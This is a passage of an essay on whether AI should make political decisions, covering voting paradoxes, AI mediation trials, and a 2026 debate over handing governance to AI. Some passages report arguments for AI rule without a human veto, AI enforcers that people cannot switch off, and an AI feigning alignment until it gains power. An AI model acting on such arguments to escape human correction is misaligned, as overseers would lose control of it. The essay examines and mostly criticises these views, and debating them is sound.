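AI probably weakens Hayek's argument wherever the knowledge already exists and someone can record it, which covers a good deal of public administration. A city could keep a record of every empty flat and broken boiler. AI weakens the argument much less where people find things out only by trying them. A reader of the Cosmos Institute essay commented that it set the bar too high, since even if perfect planning is impossible, states could still plan far more than they do now and do a lot of damage in the process. The prospect of more planning may matter more for self-government than whether a machine could replace the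 market altogether.

### A majority choice that is not there

Hayek also thought that only individuals know how important their various aims are to them. Even if an AI could learn this too, and knew exactly how every citizen ranked every policy, it might not find a policy that the majority wants, for a reason the Marquis de Condorcet discovered in 1785.

Imagine a city that can afford one housing policy and has three groups of voters of equal size:

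| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| People waiting for a home | Public flats | Rent subsidies | Looser building rules |
| Tenants | Rent subsidies | Looser building rules | Public flats |
| Would-be buyers | Looser building rules | Public flats | Rent subsidies |

None of these voters is confused. The tenants put public flats last because the flats would take years to build, and the would-be buyers put rent subsidies last because they expect them to raise prices without adding any homes. Public flats beat subsidies by two to one, since only the tenants prefer subsidies. Subsidies beat looser building rules by two to one, since only the would-be buyers prefer looser rules. And looser rules beat public flats by two to one, since only the people waiting for a home prefer the flats. Whichever policy the city chooses, two thirds of its voters would agree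 on a specific alternative they prefer.

A cleverer AI could only be more certain that no majority choice exists. But it could still produce any of the three results by choosing the order of the votes. If the city first votes between flats and subsidies, and then between the winner and looser rules, it ends up with looser rules. If it starts with subsidies against looser rules, it gets the flats. If it starts with looser rules against the flats, it gets subsidies. Whoever sets the order therefore has the real authority, even though everyone votes freely.

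The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that the trouble goes well beyond majority voting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) sets out five conditions that one might expect of any method for turning individual rankings into a ranking for the whole group:

- The method works whatever rankings people happen to have.
- It always produces a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
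- If everyone prefers one option to another, the group ranking does too.
- There is no one person whose preferences the group ranking always follows.
- How the group ranks any two options depends only on how people rank those two.

When there are more than two options, no method can meet all five conditions, not even one invented by a superintelligence. An AI that ignored people's rankings and imposed its own would never produce a cycle, but it would break the third condition as soon as everyone preferred something else.

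The political scientist William Riker took the theorem to show that government by the will of the people is an incoherent illusion. That conclusion is too strong, because the theorem proves only that every method fails for some set of rankings, not how often those rankings occur. It also gives no reason to prefer a dictator, since dictatorship breaks a different condition. Other critics think a voting method shouldn't have to meet all five conditions.

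The theorem also assumes that the method uses only the order of people's preferences, not their strength. An AI might be good at finding out how strongly people feel. Suppose each group gives each policy a score out of 10. The people waiting for a home give public flats 10, subsidies 9 and looser rules 0. The tenants give subsidies 10, looser rules 5 and flats 0, and the would-be buyers give looser rules 10, flats 5 and subsidies 4. Subsidies now win with 23 points, against 15 for each of the others. But people would learn to exaggerate, and adding up scores only works if a 9 from one group means the same as a 9 from another. Arrow thought such comparisons made no sense. Someone would have to decide how to make them, and so would help decide who gets what.

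Cycles seem to be very rare in real elections. Barbaro and Kurella (2025), in *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox*, used surveys taken after 253 elections in 59 countries to reconstruct how voters ranked the parties or candidates. They found no cycles in the 212 parliamentary elections and one in the 41 presidential elections, in Peru in 2011, which disappeared when they weighted the answers to correct for under-represented groups. Cycles may be less likely with parties, though, because many voters place them along a single line from left to right. Housing policies differ in cost, speed, location and who benefits, which leaves more room for cycles.

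If voters all place the options along the same line, and each likes an option less the further it is from their favourite, their preferences are "single-peaked" and majority voting cannot cycle. Discussion may bring this about. List, Luskin and colleagues, in *Deliberation, single-peakedness, and the possibility of meaningful democracy*, compared people's preferences before and after Deliberative Polls, in which ordinary citizens discuss an issue at length. Preferences moved closer to single-peakedness, especially on less prominent issues and among people who seemed to have deliberated more effectively. The participants didn't have to agree on an answer, but they did have to agree on what the question was about, which may be what people disagree about most on a wicked problem.

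### AI as a mediator

Deliberation is slow, and skilled mediators are scarce. Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind built an AI mediator and described it in *Science* in 2024. They called it the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who thought public decisions should rest on free and reasoned discussion.

Each member of a small group in Britain wrote a private opinion on a political question. A language model then drafted several statements that might express the group's common ground. A second model predicted how each member would rank the drafts, and a voting rule, which is also subject to Arrow's theorem, combined the predicted rankings to pick a winner. The members criticised the winning draft in writing, and the system revised it.

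Across the experiments, with 5,734 people in total, participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. They rated the machine's statements as clearer, more informative and less biased, and often moved towards a shared view afterwards. The most successful statements included dissenters' objections while still respecting the majority. The results held up in a virtual citizens' assembly with a representative sample of the British population.

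A 56% preference is narrow, but it is enough if a machine can mediate for thousands of groups at once. A bigger concern is that agreeing on a statement may not be much like agreeing on a policy, since nobody in the experiments had to pay a tax or give up a view from their window. The machine also didn't check whether what people wrote was true.

Later projects have had more at stake but less careful measurement. In early 2025 Bowling Green, Kentucky, asked residents online what they wanted for their area over the next 25 years. Nearly 8,000 people took part, and AI tools from Jigsaw, a unit of Google, helped sort about 4,000 ideas. Residents agreed on a great many of them, which was encouraging, but they judged each idea separately and didn't have to choose between them as they would with a budget. Schneier on Security's *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?*, from December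 2025, mentions large consultations on European peace and defence by the organisation Make.org, and the Scottish Parliament's funding of Comhairle, a set of open tools for public deliberation. It also mentions Team Mirai, a Japanese party that builds AI applications to engage with voters. It doesn't report that any of these projects changed a law.

AI has also failed at some political tasks. Free Systems' *Building Political Superintelligence*, an essay by a political economist who is hopeful about AI in politics, describes an experiment in which AI agents with different goals had to govern themselves. Their constitution grew from under 200 words to nearly 10,000, and they got almost nothing of substance done. In another experiment, an AI's voting recommendations on shareholder proposals matched those of professional advisers quite well, but small changes in a proposal's wording could easily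 reverse them. A mediator with that weakness would reward whichever side phrased its submissions better. In Japan, AI models told left-wing voters to support the Communist Party, apparently because the models had access to plenty of the party's website but very little from established newspapers.

None of these trials tested an AI mediator with people who were already in a bitter conflict and had something to lose. An experiment that did, with a binding decision at the end and a comparison group under a human mediator, would provide much better evidence about political problems than another round of statements. For now, the evidence suggests that AI can help people reach agreement when they are already fairly close to it. Free Systems itself accepts that many political problems come from conflicts of values "that no amount of intelligence can undo".

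### Agreements that do not hold

When people do agree, someone still has to carry out the decision. AI should help a good deal with the routine part, such as processing applications and finding people who never claimed a benefit they were due, but it will do this for whatever aim it is given. Schneier on Security describes an American federal health programme that rewards companies for using AI to quickly reject doctors' requests for "wasteful" treatment. The same technology could instead speed up the approval of necessary treatment.

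*Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), by the political scientist James Fearon, shows why an agreement can fail even when both sides would gain from it. For example, two countries might both want a territory worth 100. The stronger one has a 60% chance of winning a war, and each side would lose 10 by fighting. The stronger country can therefore expect 50 from a war and the weaker one 30. Both would do better with any division that gives the stronger country between 50 and 70.

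They might still fight if they disagree about the odds. If each thinks it has a 75% chance of winning, each expects 65 from war, and no division can give both of them that much. An AI that both sides trusted could help by giving them a better estimate, although each side would have a reason to misrepresent its own weapons to the AI.

They might also fight because a promise won't last. Suppose both know that in ten years the stronger country's chance of winning will be 80%. It will then expect 70 from a war, so it will refuse any smaller share and may be able to push the weaker country down to 10. The weaker country may therefore prefer to fight now. A superintelligence couldn't prevent this war by explaining the situation, because both sides already understand it.

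A way to make the promise credible might help. Satellites and AI could make cheating much easier to spot, on emissions as well as missiles. Free Systems suggests that rival AI companies could each accept outside inspection on condition that the others do, and compares this to arms control. With conditional promises like these, nobody has to go first. But spotting a broken promise is only useful if somebody is willing and able to respond, and the country in the example breaks its promise openly because it has become strong enough to do so.

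An AI could enforce the agreement if the countries gave it the power to punish whichever of them broke it. This would work only if neither country could take that power back on its own, since a country that could switch off the enforcer could break the agreement without being punished. The countries would only have delegated enforcement if they could still switch the AI off together, but they would have handed it over if they could not.

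## Who wants to hand decisions to AI, and on what grounds?

Some people think that AI should eventually take over most functions of government, not just treaty enforcement. In late 2026 this view became known as "handoverism", and the heads of the largest AI companies began to argue about it in public.

People in this dispute often confuse the claims that handover is likely, that it is unavoidable, and that it would be good. Handover is likely if companies and governments will probably bring it about by carrying on as they are. It is unavoidable only if nothing they could realistically do would prevent it. It could be either without being good. The AI developer whose resignation Teslo reported thought handover was unavoidable once superintelligence arrived, but preferred it only to the outcome they feared most, that everyone might die.

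In *Against Against Handover* (October 2026), Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, distinguishes handoverists from successionists, as Parekh (2026) explains in *AI*. Handoverists want people to survive and do well. Successionists think AI should replace humans as rulers of the Earth even if people suffer for it, and a few would accept human extinction. Alexander thinks almost everyone in AI safety rejects successionism, but finds handoverism plausible.

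### The case for handover

The philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues for handing decisions to AI in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, a guest post for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to superintelligence. First, AI could be more virtuous than people, because evolution did not select human character for morality, while developers can deliberately aim for compassion and honesty. Second, AI could be more intelligent, which would help with problems such as sharing out the resources of space. Third, AI could be faster. If technology advances very quickly, a threat may require a response sooner than any president or parliament could give one.

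Bentham's Bulldog argues that if people took AI's advice but kept the final decision for themselves, they would ignore the advice they most needed. If a slaveholding society had consulted a wise AI, the AI would have told the owners to free their slaves, and the owners would probably have carried on as before. The mistakes a society has not yet corrected tend to be the ones its members least want to correct. Bentham's Bulldog's own example is the suffering of wild animals, which most people have never thought about and would probably go on ignoring even if a superintelligence told them it mattered.

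This is the best argument in the essay, but it depends on the AI being right about morality. People who refused the advice of an AI with terrible values would look just as stubborn.

Bentham's Bulldog also compares a human veto over AI to letting a beginner veto Magnus Carlsen's chess moves. But a veto can be worth having even if the people who use it are usually wrong. Suppose an AI makes 1,000 decisions, 10 of them disastrous, and people veto 50 of the good decisions and 5 of the disasters. Then 50 of the 55 vetoes are mistakes, but if a disaster does 100 times as much harm as losing a good decision, the vetoes prevent ten times as much harm as they cause. This benefit is harder to see in the chess example, because Carlsen rarely plays a disastrous move and nobody doubts that he is trying to win.

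The case for handover also depends on how much there is to gain. Bentham's Bulldog compares three futures. In the best, AIs work out the correct moral theory, if there is one, and act on it. In the second, they follow a compromise among reasonable theories, giving each influence in proportion to the number of people who would accept it after careful reflection. In the third, nobody steers the world by any moral theory, which is what Bentham's Bulldog expects if people stay in charge. If the best future is worth 100, Bentham's Bulldog guesses that the compromise is worth less than 10, and the unguided future less than a tenth as much as the compromise.

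If the compromise is worth 10, a future without a handover is worth 1, and a handover leads either to the compromise or to a future worth nothing, then the handover is a good bet whenever it has more than a 1 in 10 chance of leading to the compromise. The required chance rises if a failed handover could end in something worse than nothing, such as suffering on a huge scale. People would also do better to wait if waiting improved the odds, and Bentham's Bulldog wants to wait.

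### Six conditions

Bentham's Bulldog would hand most important decisions only to AIs that meet these conditions:

| Condition | What would show that an AI meets it |
|---|---|
| Alignment | It stays friendly in important situations where it could misbehave, or researchers can read its motives from its inner workings |
| Philosophical aptitude | It wants to find moral truths and changes its mind for good reasons, and professional philosophers rate it above the best humans |
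| No lock-in | Its values can still change in response to new evidence |
| Coherence | Its preferences are stable and change only for good reasons |
| Intelligence | It is immensely superior to people before it takes most decisions |
| Testing | It has done well at smaller jobs, such as running a company, and has then advised on major decisions for a time |

No current AI meets them all. Bentham's Bulldog says that today's models don't have consistent and stable preferences, for instance.

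The conditions would also be hard to check together. Professional philosophers might be able to tell that an AI is slightly better at philosophy than they are. But if the AI were immensely superior, the gap would probably be what Rost calls radical, and the philosophers could no longer assess it. Mathematicians can trust a proof they don't understand if a checker has approved every step, but ethics has no such checker. Bentham's Bulldog acknowledges the problem but thinks it is far from hopeless.

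Evidence of alignment has a similar weakness, since an AI that wanted power would have good reason to behave well until it had it. Bentham's Bulldog expects people to find out whether they have solved alignment fairly soon after advanced AI arrives, partly because tools for understanding AI are improving and partly because a misaligned superintelligence might kill everyone. That second kind of evidence would come too late to help anyone decide whether to hand decisions to AI.

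If handover happens early, Bentham's Bulldog would like people to be able to reverse it through a legal process similar to a constitutional convention. A handover that people could reverse would only be delegation. But the same essay says that a full handover would require giving AIs control over the legal system, so the AIs would run the process for reversing it.

Bentham's Bulldog also doubts that leaving people in charge is the safer starting point, since people have locked in harmful institutions for very long periods. People have done that, but handing power to an AI is still harder to undo than keeping it. If people regret keeping power, they can hand it over later, but they may need the AI's permission to get it back.

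Another danger is that a company or government might build an AI that serves only its maker's interests and then put it in charge. Bentham's Bulldog suggests that governments could require the leading companies' AIs to agree on any plan, with investigators to check that they aren't colluding. This would protect well against one company's selfishness, but less well against errors that all the AIs had picked up from largely the same training data.

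### Would handover disenfranchise people?

Under handover, most people would have no say in the most important decisions. Bentham's Bulldog replies that democracies already leave decisions to elected representatives and don't let children vote. But voters can remove their representatives, and children get the vote when they grow up. Bentham's Bulldog also finds it plausible that democratic participation is valuable only because of the decisions it leads to, a view many political philosophers reject.

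A more unusual reply is that human rule could disenfranchise far more beings than handing power to AI would. If AIs can be conscious, most conscious beings in the future may be digital, and a human electorate might treat them terribly. Bentham's Bulldog therefore suggests giving digital minds economic and political rights. Power would then pass to them gradually as their numbers grew, much as it passes from one generation to the next. This would fit the liberal tradition of extending rights to everyone whose welfare matters. But software is easy to copy, so a town of 40,000 people could be outvoted within an afternoon, and whoever made the copies might have much influence over their votes.

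This reply depends mostly on how many digital minds there could be. Bentham's Bulldog cites an estimate by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that there could be a quadrillion times as many digital minds as humans, but warns readers not to take the figure too literally. If handover raised each digital mind's chance of good treatment by only one in a million, it would still be expected to benefit a billion digital minds for every human who lost the vote. The expected harm would be just as large if handover lowered that chance by the same amount. The number of digital minds therefore affects how much is at stake, but not whether handover would help or harm them. To know that, people would have to know how the AIs in charge would treat other digital minds, which depends on alignment.

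Bentham's Bulldog also offers a compromise, in which people keep the solar system and a large share of resources while AIs decide what to do with the rest of the universe. Few people have plans for other galaxies, so they would give up little that they care about now, and self-government on Earth might survive almost unchanged. But the deal has the same weakness that can lead Fearon's two countries to war, because the AIs would keep growing stronger and people could rely only on the AIs' virtue if the AIs later wanted the solar system too.

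### Forms of AI rule

Alexander's essay describes five forms of AI rule: Kemalist AI, President Claude, Parliament of Angels, Night Watchman and God. Parekh's illustration arranges them along a slider that starts with today's human rule. Turkey's army several times removed elected governments in the name of Kemalism, the republic's founding ideology, so "Kemalist AI" suggests an AI that leaves politics to people unless they threaten certain basic principles. "President Claude" suggests an AI in an office that people hold now, and "Parliament of Angels" suggests a group of AIs that decide together. In libertarian thought, a night-watchman state protects people from violence, theft and fraud and otherwise leaves them alone.

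In the most far-reaching form of handover, "God", people who had satisfied themselves that a godlike AI was fully aligned would ask it to "please arrange the world as you see fit". Teslo thinks Alexander favours this form, and doubts that anyone could ever establish that an AI was so benevolent. Teslo regards *AI 2040*, a proposal by some of the best-known people in AI safety, as the most concrete account of handover so far.

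Someone who says they favour handover could mean any of these forms, which differ greatly in how much self-government they would take away. A night watchman that only stopped violence could leave a people to make nearly all of its own laws, and a guardian of basic principles might not seem very different from a strict constitutional court. An AI president whom voters could remove after four years would be an extreme case of delegation. Under "God", people would make no binding decisions except those the AI allowed.

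Supporters also have to decide whether AIs should preserve something close to the values people hold now or keep reasoning about morality and change their minds. Bentham's Bulldog strongly prefers AIs that keep reasoning, and asks readers to imagine that the ancient Egyptians had fixed their values for every later society. Bentham's Bulldog also argues that values nobody fixes will drift over long periods anyway, so it is better for them to drift towards what careful reflection supports. This is a good argument against locking in current values but a weaker one for letting AI do the reflecting, because a people that changes its values through its own arguments is still governing itself.

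Parekh rejects the choice between these forms and expects billions of AIs working for eight billion people, rather than one or two running everything. That would spread the power of AI more widely, but people would still need a way to make decisions that bind everyone.

### The comparison with self-driving cars

*Scoop* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report on views inside Anthropic, describes how supporters of handing decisions to AI compare it to self-driving cars. They argue that once statistics show that machines drive more safely than people, people should drive far less, or not at all. Similarly, they argue that once AI can demonstrably cure diseases and prevent disasters better than anyone, refusing to give it control would be irrational or even unethical.

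The argument works well for driving because nearly everyone agrees that fewer deaths are better, and anyone can count them. Suppose human drivers cause 12 deaths per billion miles, and a fleet of self-driving cars covers 250 million miles without causing any. A fleet only as safe as human drivers would cause about 3 deaths on average over that distance, with only about a 5% chance of causing none. Another few hundred million miles would provide much stronger evidence.

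Nobody could collect such evidence about an AI president. A country has one president at a time, no two crises are alike, and the effects of a policy may take decades to appear. Voters also disagree about what counts as success. If a president cut both unemployment and immigration, some voters would consider both successes, while others would consider the cut in immigration a failure.

People may disagree about the aim even in decisions about life and death. A hospital with one donor kidney might have to choose between a 30-year-old who would gain 30 years of life and a 60-year-old who would gain 12 but has waited much longer. An AI could estimate the years more accurately than any doctor, but its estimates wouldn't determine how much the waiting should count. Protecting people from harming themselves, another benefit that Mills says supporters have in mind, is more contentious still, because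 it might mean a ban on motorbikes as well as fewer suicides.

A self-driving car also has much less power than a ruler. People delegate the driving to it, but the passenger chooses the destination, and a regulator can take the car off the road if it starts killing people. The record of self-driving cars could justify giving AI many well-defined jobs, including some very important ones, as long as people can still measure its performance and take the jobs back.

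### The dispute of late 2026

Dean Ball, who leads OpenAI's Strategic Futures team, launched a blog in August on how to restructure free societies so that they preserve individual rights and agency (Ball, 2026, *Introducing Intelligence Age*). In a lecture at Harvard on 22 October, Ball described a "silent consensus" among people in the AI industry that machines will end up running society whatever anyone does. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) reports that Ball said they agree "because people share the intuition that it is inevitable", and did not accuse them of thinking it good.

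Ball said "I despise the silent consensus" and argued that its adherents overestimate how quickly AI displaces people. Ball said that five or ten years ago they would have expected AI as capable as today's to cause much more unemployment than it has. This is stronger evidence against their timing than against their conclusion, since employers may just be slow to change. Ball also admitted that the argument could be wrong, and that if companies run by AI alone begin to beat companies run by people, "many foundational tenets of liberalism" may have to go.

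Teslo's essay followed on 11 November, three weeks after Teslo moved to San Francisco. Teslo found that many people there saw rule by a benevolent AI as one of the better outcomes, and asked what democracy would mean under such an AI and when most of humanity would get to consent to it. On 16 November the investor Bill Gurley urged everyone thinking about AI to learn the word "handoverism". Two days later OpenAI published Ball's lecture. *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026) notes that the views in the lecture were not necessarily OpenAI's.

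Other leading figures in AI rejected handover that month. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called a gradual handover of society's future to AI a "terrible idea" at a *New York Times* event (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote after a mathematical breakthrough at Anthropic that people should not accept "a 'handover' of society to AI". Mowshowitz notes that Jan Leike, who joined Anthropic in 2024 to work on alignment, also disavowed the silent consensus.

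On 25 November Mills reported that people inside Anthropic commonly think superintelligent AI should make some decisions in humanity's place. According to people familiar with internal discussions, some employees had come to agree that humanity will hand over authority, and in many cases should. Mills also described a slide, revealed in a court case, that gave Anthropic's vision as a "utopia ruled by god in a box". Mowshowitz dates the slide to 2023 and doubts that the company ever fully approved it.

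Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted to surrender human free will to AI. He distinguished letting AI govern from letting it complete a whole task, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. Constantin (2026), in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*, reports that Amodei, like Altman, called handing governance to AI "a terrible idea", but had a "mixed" view of automating whole tasks. In his view, companies might have to slow some uses so that people could adapt to losing jobs, and limit how freely AI builds the next generation of AI. Axios stood by its report.

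Amodei's earlier statements support both handing decisions to AI and keeping people in charge. In February, according to Mills, he told the *New York Times* that in life-critical cases "we really want to turn it over" to AI, and told CBS that democracies may eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their adversaries deploy them first. In 2024 he imagined AI systems leading research projects and giving orders to human scientists. His essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, from the same year, suggested a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in people. But he has also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they make worse decisions. In September he told CBS that elected governments might need some kind of joint oversight of the technology.

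The distinction between governing and completing tasks reconciles most of these statements. Leading a research project is a task, and perhaps so is operating a weapon, though that description fits less well when the weapon chooses whom to kill. Distributing a society's resources is hard to call anything but governing. But Amodei suggested it as one possibility and added that the distribution could derive from human values, so it is weak evidence that he wants AI to govern.

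Mowshowitz found the denial consistent with everything else Amodei had said in public. Connor Williams, in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* (2026), thought one could reasonably infer support for handover from Amodei's writing and from more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders. Williams may have had in mind Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder. According to Parekh, Brown spoke of an expected "handoff" in a 2025 interview, though he could expect one without wanting it.

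Lovely (2026) raises a different objection in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, arguing that a legitimate democratic process would begin by asking whether to build such AI at all. Lovely notes that Anthropic once asked about 1,000 Americans to help revise the principles that guide Claude, but the company decided what to do with their answers. The objection applies equally to OpenAI and Meta, whose leaders reject handover while building the systems that could make it possible.

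All of these companies have something to gain from the dispute. OpenAI and Meta compete with Anthropic, which went public the week OpenAI published Ball's lecture. Mowshowitz thinks "top AI executives" in Mills's report mostly means OpenAI. Amodei accused unnamed rivals of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning", in which they repeat slogans about human control without changing what they build. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's head of AI, sided with him against the slogans. Amodei has an interest too, because handover is very unpopular with the public. Politicians have noticed, including Wes Moore, the governor of Maryland and a possible presidential candidate, who said that God gave dominion over the Earth to people, "not to robots, not to agents."

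Any chief executive would therefore have good reason to deny supporting handing decisions to AI, whatever they believed. What the companies delegate to their own AI agents is better evidence than their statements, and it varies less between companies.

### Is handover unavoidable?

Bentham's Bulldog thinks people will probably not make most important decisions in the distant future, because AI will be so much more capable that competition will favour whoever lets it decide. An OpenAI employee who writes as "roon" made a similar point in a post that Mowshowitz quotes. In it, roon wrote that whatever goal organisations start with, they end up bringing about the machine future faster and "giving more of oneself to it".

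Bentham's Bulldog allows for an exception, however, if there is "a very high level of top-down coordination". Handover is then likely unless governments act together, which is a much weaker claim than that it is unavoidable. Some developers seem to think the same. Teslo told the *New York Times* that some people in San Francisco want an external force to stop them because they feel unable to stop on their own, so they evidently believe that somebody could stop them.

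Bentham's Bulldog also warns against short-term measures to prevent handover, because they lower the odds that it ever happens. This is in some tension with the claim that handover is inevitable, since such measures could then only delay it. The warning makes more sense if it is about the good kind of handover, to wise and reflective AIs, which Bentham's Bulldog never says is inevitable.

Mowshowitz thinks handover is a bad plan, but that every alternative is worse except not building superintelligence. Mowshowitz argues that AI companies have nothing better to offer, though they know people don't want handover. The computer scientist Boaz Barak has suggested one way to build very powerful AI and keep people in charge of it. People would use monitoring to control aligned AIs, which would stay far enough ahead of misaligned ones to keep them from endangering the world. But Barak thinks this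 will fail on the current path. It would need a limit on the speed of progress, and according to Mowshowitz, Barak doesn't know a good way to set or enforce one.

Mowshowitz and Barak therefore agree that people can avoid handover only if someone restrains the development of AI, though Mowshowitz would restrain it much more. Whether governments could achieve either level of restraint is a political question, and knowing how AI works doesn't make anyone an expert on politics.

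### How many insiders favour handover?

Nobody has published a survey of who wants to hand decisions to AI. According to Parekh, Teslo estimated that 30 to 40% of the AI safety community outside the AI companies holds some version of handoverism, and that the share is higher among people in core roles at the companies. The estimate is based on conversations during Teslo's first weeks in San Francisco, and people who wanted to talk about handover may have been easier to find. Ball told Axios that the silent consensus was "extraordinarily common" in AI safety circles. Williams calls handoverism mainstream in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has many members in AI safety. Teslo, Ball and Williams all oppose handover, so they have some reason to emphasise how popular it is.

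The estimates also mix people who want handover with people who expect it. Parekh says that the views Teslo describes range from welcoming a benevolent superintelligence to accepting one to avoid something worse. Williams then cites the same 30 to 40% as the share that "supports" handover. Ball was more careful, telling Axios, "People don't always think it's good. Some people do."

An anonymous survey of staff at the main companies could separate the two groups. The questions would have to cover whether they expect AI to hold lasting authority over major public decisions, whether they think governments could prevent that, and whether they would want governments to. The questions should also specify the form of AI rule, since someone who would welcome an AI limited to keeping people safe might be horrified by one with unlimited power.

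## Does better judgement give an AI the right to govern?

People who favour handover usually start from the claim that AI will make better decisions than people do. Even if it does, they still need an argument that deciding well gives it the right to decide. Cyr (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence, Government Decisions and Legitimate Authority*, applies the old distinction between theoretical and practical authority. A theoretical authority, such as a good weather forecaster, gives people reasons to believe something, while a practical authority, such as a legislature passing a tax, gives them reasons to act. An excellent record seems to give an AI only theoretical authority.

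Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen's *Estlund on Epistocracy* (2012) sets out a well-known argument for rule by those who know best. Political questions have true answers, only a small elite knows them, and whoever knows them should rule, so the elite should rule. A superior AI could take the elite's place. Some democrats reply that political questions are matters of preference and have no true answers. Almost nobody believes this about slavery, though it may be true of the colour of a town's buses. Others reply that everyone has about the same amount of political knowledge, which would be hard to maintain if an AI outperformed everyone. David Estlund, in *Democratic Authority* (2007), accepts neither reply. He disputes the premise that whoever knows the answers should rule.

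### Guardians

In the *Republic*, Plato compared the city to a ship whose sailors fight over the helm although none has learned to navigate. He wanted philosophers to rule after decades of training, and he denied the guardians private property and families to give them less reason to abuse their power. John Stuart Mill later proposed a milder form of epistocracy, or rule by those who know more, in which educated people would get extra votes.

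The philosopher Jason Brennan makes the best-known recent case for epistocracy. According to Bryan Caplan's *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet*, Brennan thinks excluding uninformed and irrational voters would at least be less unjust than letting everyone vote. Brennan argues that incompetence disqualifies people from holding power over others, much as it disqualifies jurors, because a defendant has a right to a competent jury. He doesn't claim that knowledge entitles anyone to power.

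This is weaker support for AI rule than it might seem. If competence means meeting a fixed minimum, voters who met it before a superior AI arrived still meet it afterwards. If it means being nearly as good as the best available ruler, the AI's arrival would disqualify every human, including the epistocrats. Even if voters are disqualified, it takes another argument to show that the AI should govern in their place.

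The political scientist Robert Dahl wrote what Rost considers the most sustained modern critique of guardianship. Dahl thought that ruling well demands more knowledge and virtue than anyone can have in practice, and that no group had ever shown that it had enough of either. Both objections rest partly on human failings. An AI might master medicine, energy and war at once, which no human guardian can. It also has no family to favour and no use for wealth, so it would meet Plato's conditions without any sacrifice. But Dahl also argued that governing involves trade-offs between values, which technical knowledge can't settle. And while an AI might not be greedy, the company that trains it might be, or the AI might have acquired aims that nobody intended.

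Dahl's other objections would apply even to a perfect guardian. People would still need a way to pick the right one. Following an expert's advice would still differ from giving up the final say, since a patient can stop listening to the doctor. And people who never governed would miss the chance to develop through governing.

### From expert to boss

Estlund distinguishes the power to give people a moral duty by commanding them from the moral permission to enforce the command. A government needs the first to give its citizens a duty to pay a tax, and the second to jail those who refuse. Knowing what the tax should be provides neither. Estlund calls the assumption that such knowledge is enough the "expert/boss fallacy", and asks the expert, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor may know which operation a patient needs, but the right to operate comes mainly from the patient's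 consent. Most citizens have never consented to their government, so its right to rule must have another source.

In *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (Cato Unbound, 2006), part of a debate with Caplan, Estlund considers the principle that whoever knows best may make and enforce the laws. If Catholicism were true, this principle would let Catholics rule everyone else, and Estlund thinks the argument is no better when it is made for economists. In his view, a claim to expertise can justify power only if it is acceptable from every reasonable point of view, including many mistaken ones. Objections from people who are crazy or vicious don't count. He suspects that no ranking of citizens by political wisdom would pass this test, because even a well-educated group might share a trait that distorts its moral judgement and that nobody has thought to check for.

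An AI would pass part of Estlund's test more easily than a human elite. If it had correctly forecast the course of 20 epidemics, nobody could reasonably deny that it was good at this. But people could reasonably doubt its judgement about what the young owe the old, or suspect that its training had biased it. Lechterman's *The Perfect Politician* cites a 2021 survey in which 51% of Europeans supported replacing at least some politicians with AI, as did more than 75% of Chinese respondents but only 31% of British ones. Estlund's test isn't a vote, but it would be odd to dismiss such widespread doubts as crazy or vicious.

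These doubts could fade, and Estlund's theory might then no longer support democracy over rule by AI. Estlund values democracy for more than its fairness, because a coin flip is also fair, in that no one has more influence over the result than anyone else. People also want a procedure that tends to get things right. A jury's verdict is binding even when it is wrong, partly because trials are a fairly good way of finding the truth. Estlund thinks democratic laws are binding for a similar reason, and that democracy is better at finding right answers than any other procedure that all reasonable views can accept. If all reasonable people came to accept an AI as the better judge, his theory would seem to support rule by the AI.

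In *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (Cato Unbound, 2006), Caplan objected that "because I know best" is a more satisfactory answer to Estlund's question than "because there are more of us". He also argued that the acceptability test comes close to assuming democracy in order to defend it. He has a point, since much depends on who decides which views are reasonable, and some apparently reasonable people reject democracy. Estlund had granted in an earlier essay that political knowledge would give whoever had it a claim to power "of some importance", though not a conclusive one.

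### Raz's test

Joseph Raz's theory is more promising for an AI ruler. Raz thought that authority exists to help people do what they already have reason to do. Placani (2021), in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, sets out his conditions for legitimate authority. Under the "normal justification thesis", an authority is legitimate if people are likely to follow the reasons that already apply to them better by accepting its directives as binding than by trying to follow those reasons directly. Under the "independence condition", complying with those reasons must also matter more than deciding for oneself. The authority should base its directives on its subjects' existing reasons, and the directives then replace the subjects' own judgement on the matter.

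To benefit from an AI's better judgement, people may have to obey orders that look wrong to them. Suppose a resident of the hypothetical town faces 100 yes-or-no decisions about water use in a drought. Alone, the resident would get 80 right. The AI gets 95 right, and its mistakes are independent of the resident's. On average, they will disagree on 23 of the decisions, and the AI will be right on 19 of those. A resident who obeys only when they agree with the AI still gets 80 right, and would have to obey when they disagree as well to get 95.

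A superior AI could do better on Raz's test than any human government. Raz thought an expert pharmacologist might not be subject to the government's authority on drug safety, because the expert would gain nothing by obeying. No expert would be exempt from a superior AI's authority on that ground.

The independence condition would protect some decisions from an AI's authority. Kirby (2017) explains in *The Service Conception* that Raz thought people partly create their own moral world through their choices, so someone may have more reason to choose a career for themselves than to accept the ideal one on orders. The condition is harder to apply to self-government, because one voter among thousands does not decide alone how much water to take from the reservoir, and may well lose the vote. Using the condition to defend democracy requires showing that deciding together is valuable in the way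 that deciding for oneself is.

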